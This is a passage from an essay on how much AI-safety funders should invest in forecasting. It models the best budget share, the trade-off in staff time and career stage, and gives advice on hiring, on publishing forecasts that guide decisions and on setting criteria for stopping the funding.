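The best share is a little over 2 per cent, about a fifth of the ceiling. It rises only to about 2.6 per cent if the first half of the gain takes 5 per cent of the budget instead of 1, though the net effect then falls to 1.6 per cent. On a curve of this shape with a maximum gain of 12.5 per cent, the best share never exceeds 3 per cent. A different curve could give a different answer, and the maximum gain is an invented figure. But anyone who wants a tenth of the field's resources for forecasting must argue for a much larger gain, or for returns that hardly diminish.

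One of Rosenberg's reasons for optimism is that he expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper, so that a policy researcher could get an answer to exactly the question they have. In the model, making forecasts only ten times cheaper raises the net effect from about 6 per cent to 10 per cent, but lowers the best share of the budget to spend on them to about 1 per cent. So even if Rosenberg is right that forecasts will become much more useful, funders should still spend a smaller proportion of their money on them.

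So far the model has treated a dollar for forecasting and a dollar for direct work as interchangeable. People are less so, and Coefficient Giving says that staff time, more than money, limits how fast it can expand. Let $t$ be how productive a forecaster would be in direct work, compared with the average person there. The ceiling on the share of people becomes

$$x = \frac{g}{g+t}$$

With the 12.5 per cent gain, the break-even share for forecasting is 20 per cent if forecasters would be half as productive at direct work as the average direct worker, and 6 per cent if they would be twice as productive. The field loses little safety work when a statistician with no aptitude for safety research takes up forecasting, but it loses a lot when a brilliant engineer who could be building safeguards does.

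If Emrik is right that forecasting builds few skills for direct work, how much the field loses when someone forecasts instead also depends on their career stage. Someone who has forecast for ten years may have no good alternative, so moving them would gain little. A graduate who chooses forecasting misses a first year of research and some of what it would have taught them. A field might therefore do best to keep its experienced forecasters but not train many more.

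### Whom to hire, what to publish and when to stop

A funder who believes the prioritisation claim should hire people who know the decisions well. In 2025 Coefficient Giving lost three of its best-known thinkers about AI strategy, Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith. Berger was glad that other organisations now do such work, but said he increasingly needed researchers who could turn it into grants, because it takes much more work to get from a good theoretical paper to a funding plan. A safety researcher or grantmaker who forecasts one day a week may be a better choice than a full-time forecaster, and also keeps their skills for direct work.

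The forecast can be a private memo if only one funder faces the choice, but a public report makes sense when many people face similar choices, as with Epoch AI's data. Either way, the forecaster should state the threshold at which the choice would change, which in the invented example is a 40 per cent chance of short timelines. In its last call for forecasting tools, Coefficient Giving similarly asked for forecasts that guide action. It gave the example of a candidate's chance of winning an election rising from 45 to 60 per cent, which doesn't help most people decide what to do. An estimate of emissions under a particular carbon tax is more useful.

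Before commissioning a forecast, the funder can write down what they would do after each possible answer. If they would do the same thing every time, they should not pay for the forecast. They should also stop funding forecasts for a decision when staff and budget can no longer be reassigned, when a small panel already puts the probability far from the level that would change the decision, or when the forecaster's accuracy on similar questions falls below what the decision needs.

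A funder who believes the persuasion claim needs writers and people who meet officials. When Green-Lowe visited congressional offices in late 2024 and early 2025, staff in at least five of them were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers, and one member of Congress didn't know that language models are hard to interpret. These people needed someone to explain the basics and ask for a particular vote, and a better timelines model would not have helped them much.

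Publications then have to be readable and should include a specific request. Writers can also test different versions on small groups first to see which increase support for safety and which mainly increase support for racing. That would at least replace the invented 70 and 30 per cent with an estimate. They should stop when the intended audience already agrees, or when the likely harm, including the trust they will lose if the warning appears to fail, outweighs the benefit.

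A forecaster who both campaigns and helps people choose between programmes can face conflicting demands. People choosing between programmes need to know how uncertain the forecast is, but a campaigner may be tempted to leave that out. If one team does both jobs, its funder should ask to see the estimate before anyone turns it into a story.

Abramovitch thinks forecasters have had long enough to show that their work is useful, while the Founders Pledge researcher thinks it is far too early to tell. Funders can settle this for future grants by agreeing at the start which decision the work should affect and by what date. The decision might be how to divide next year's safety budget, if the forecast is meant to help set priorities, or whether a named committee takes up a bill, if it is meant to persuade. If nobody can show by that date that the forecast affected the decision, the funder should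 stop funding the work.
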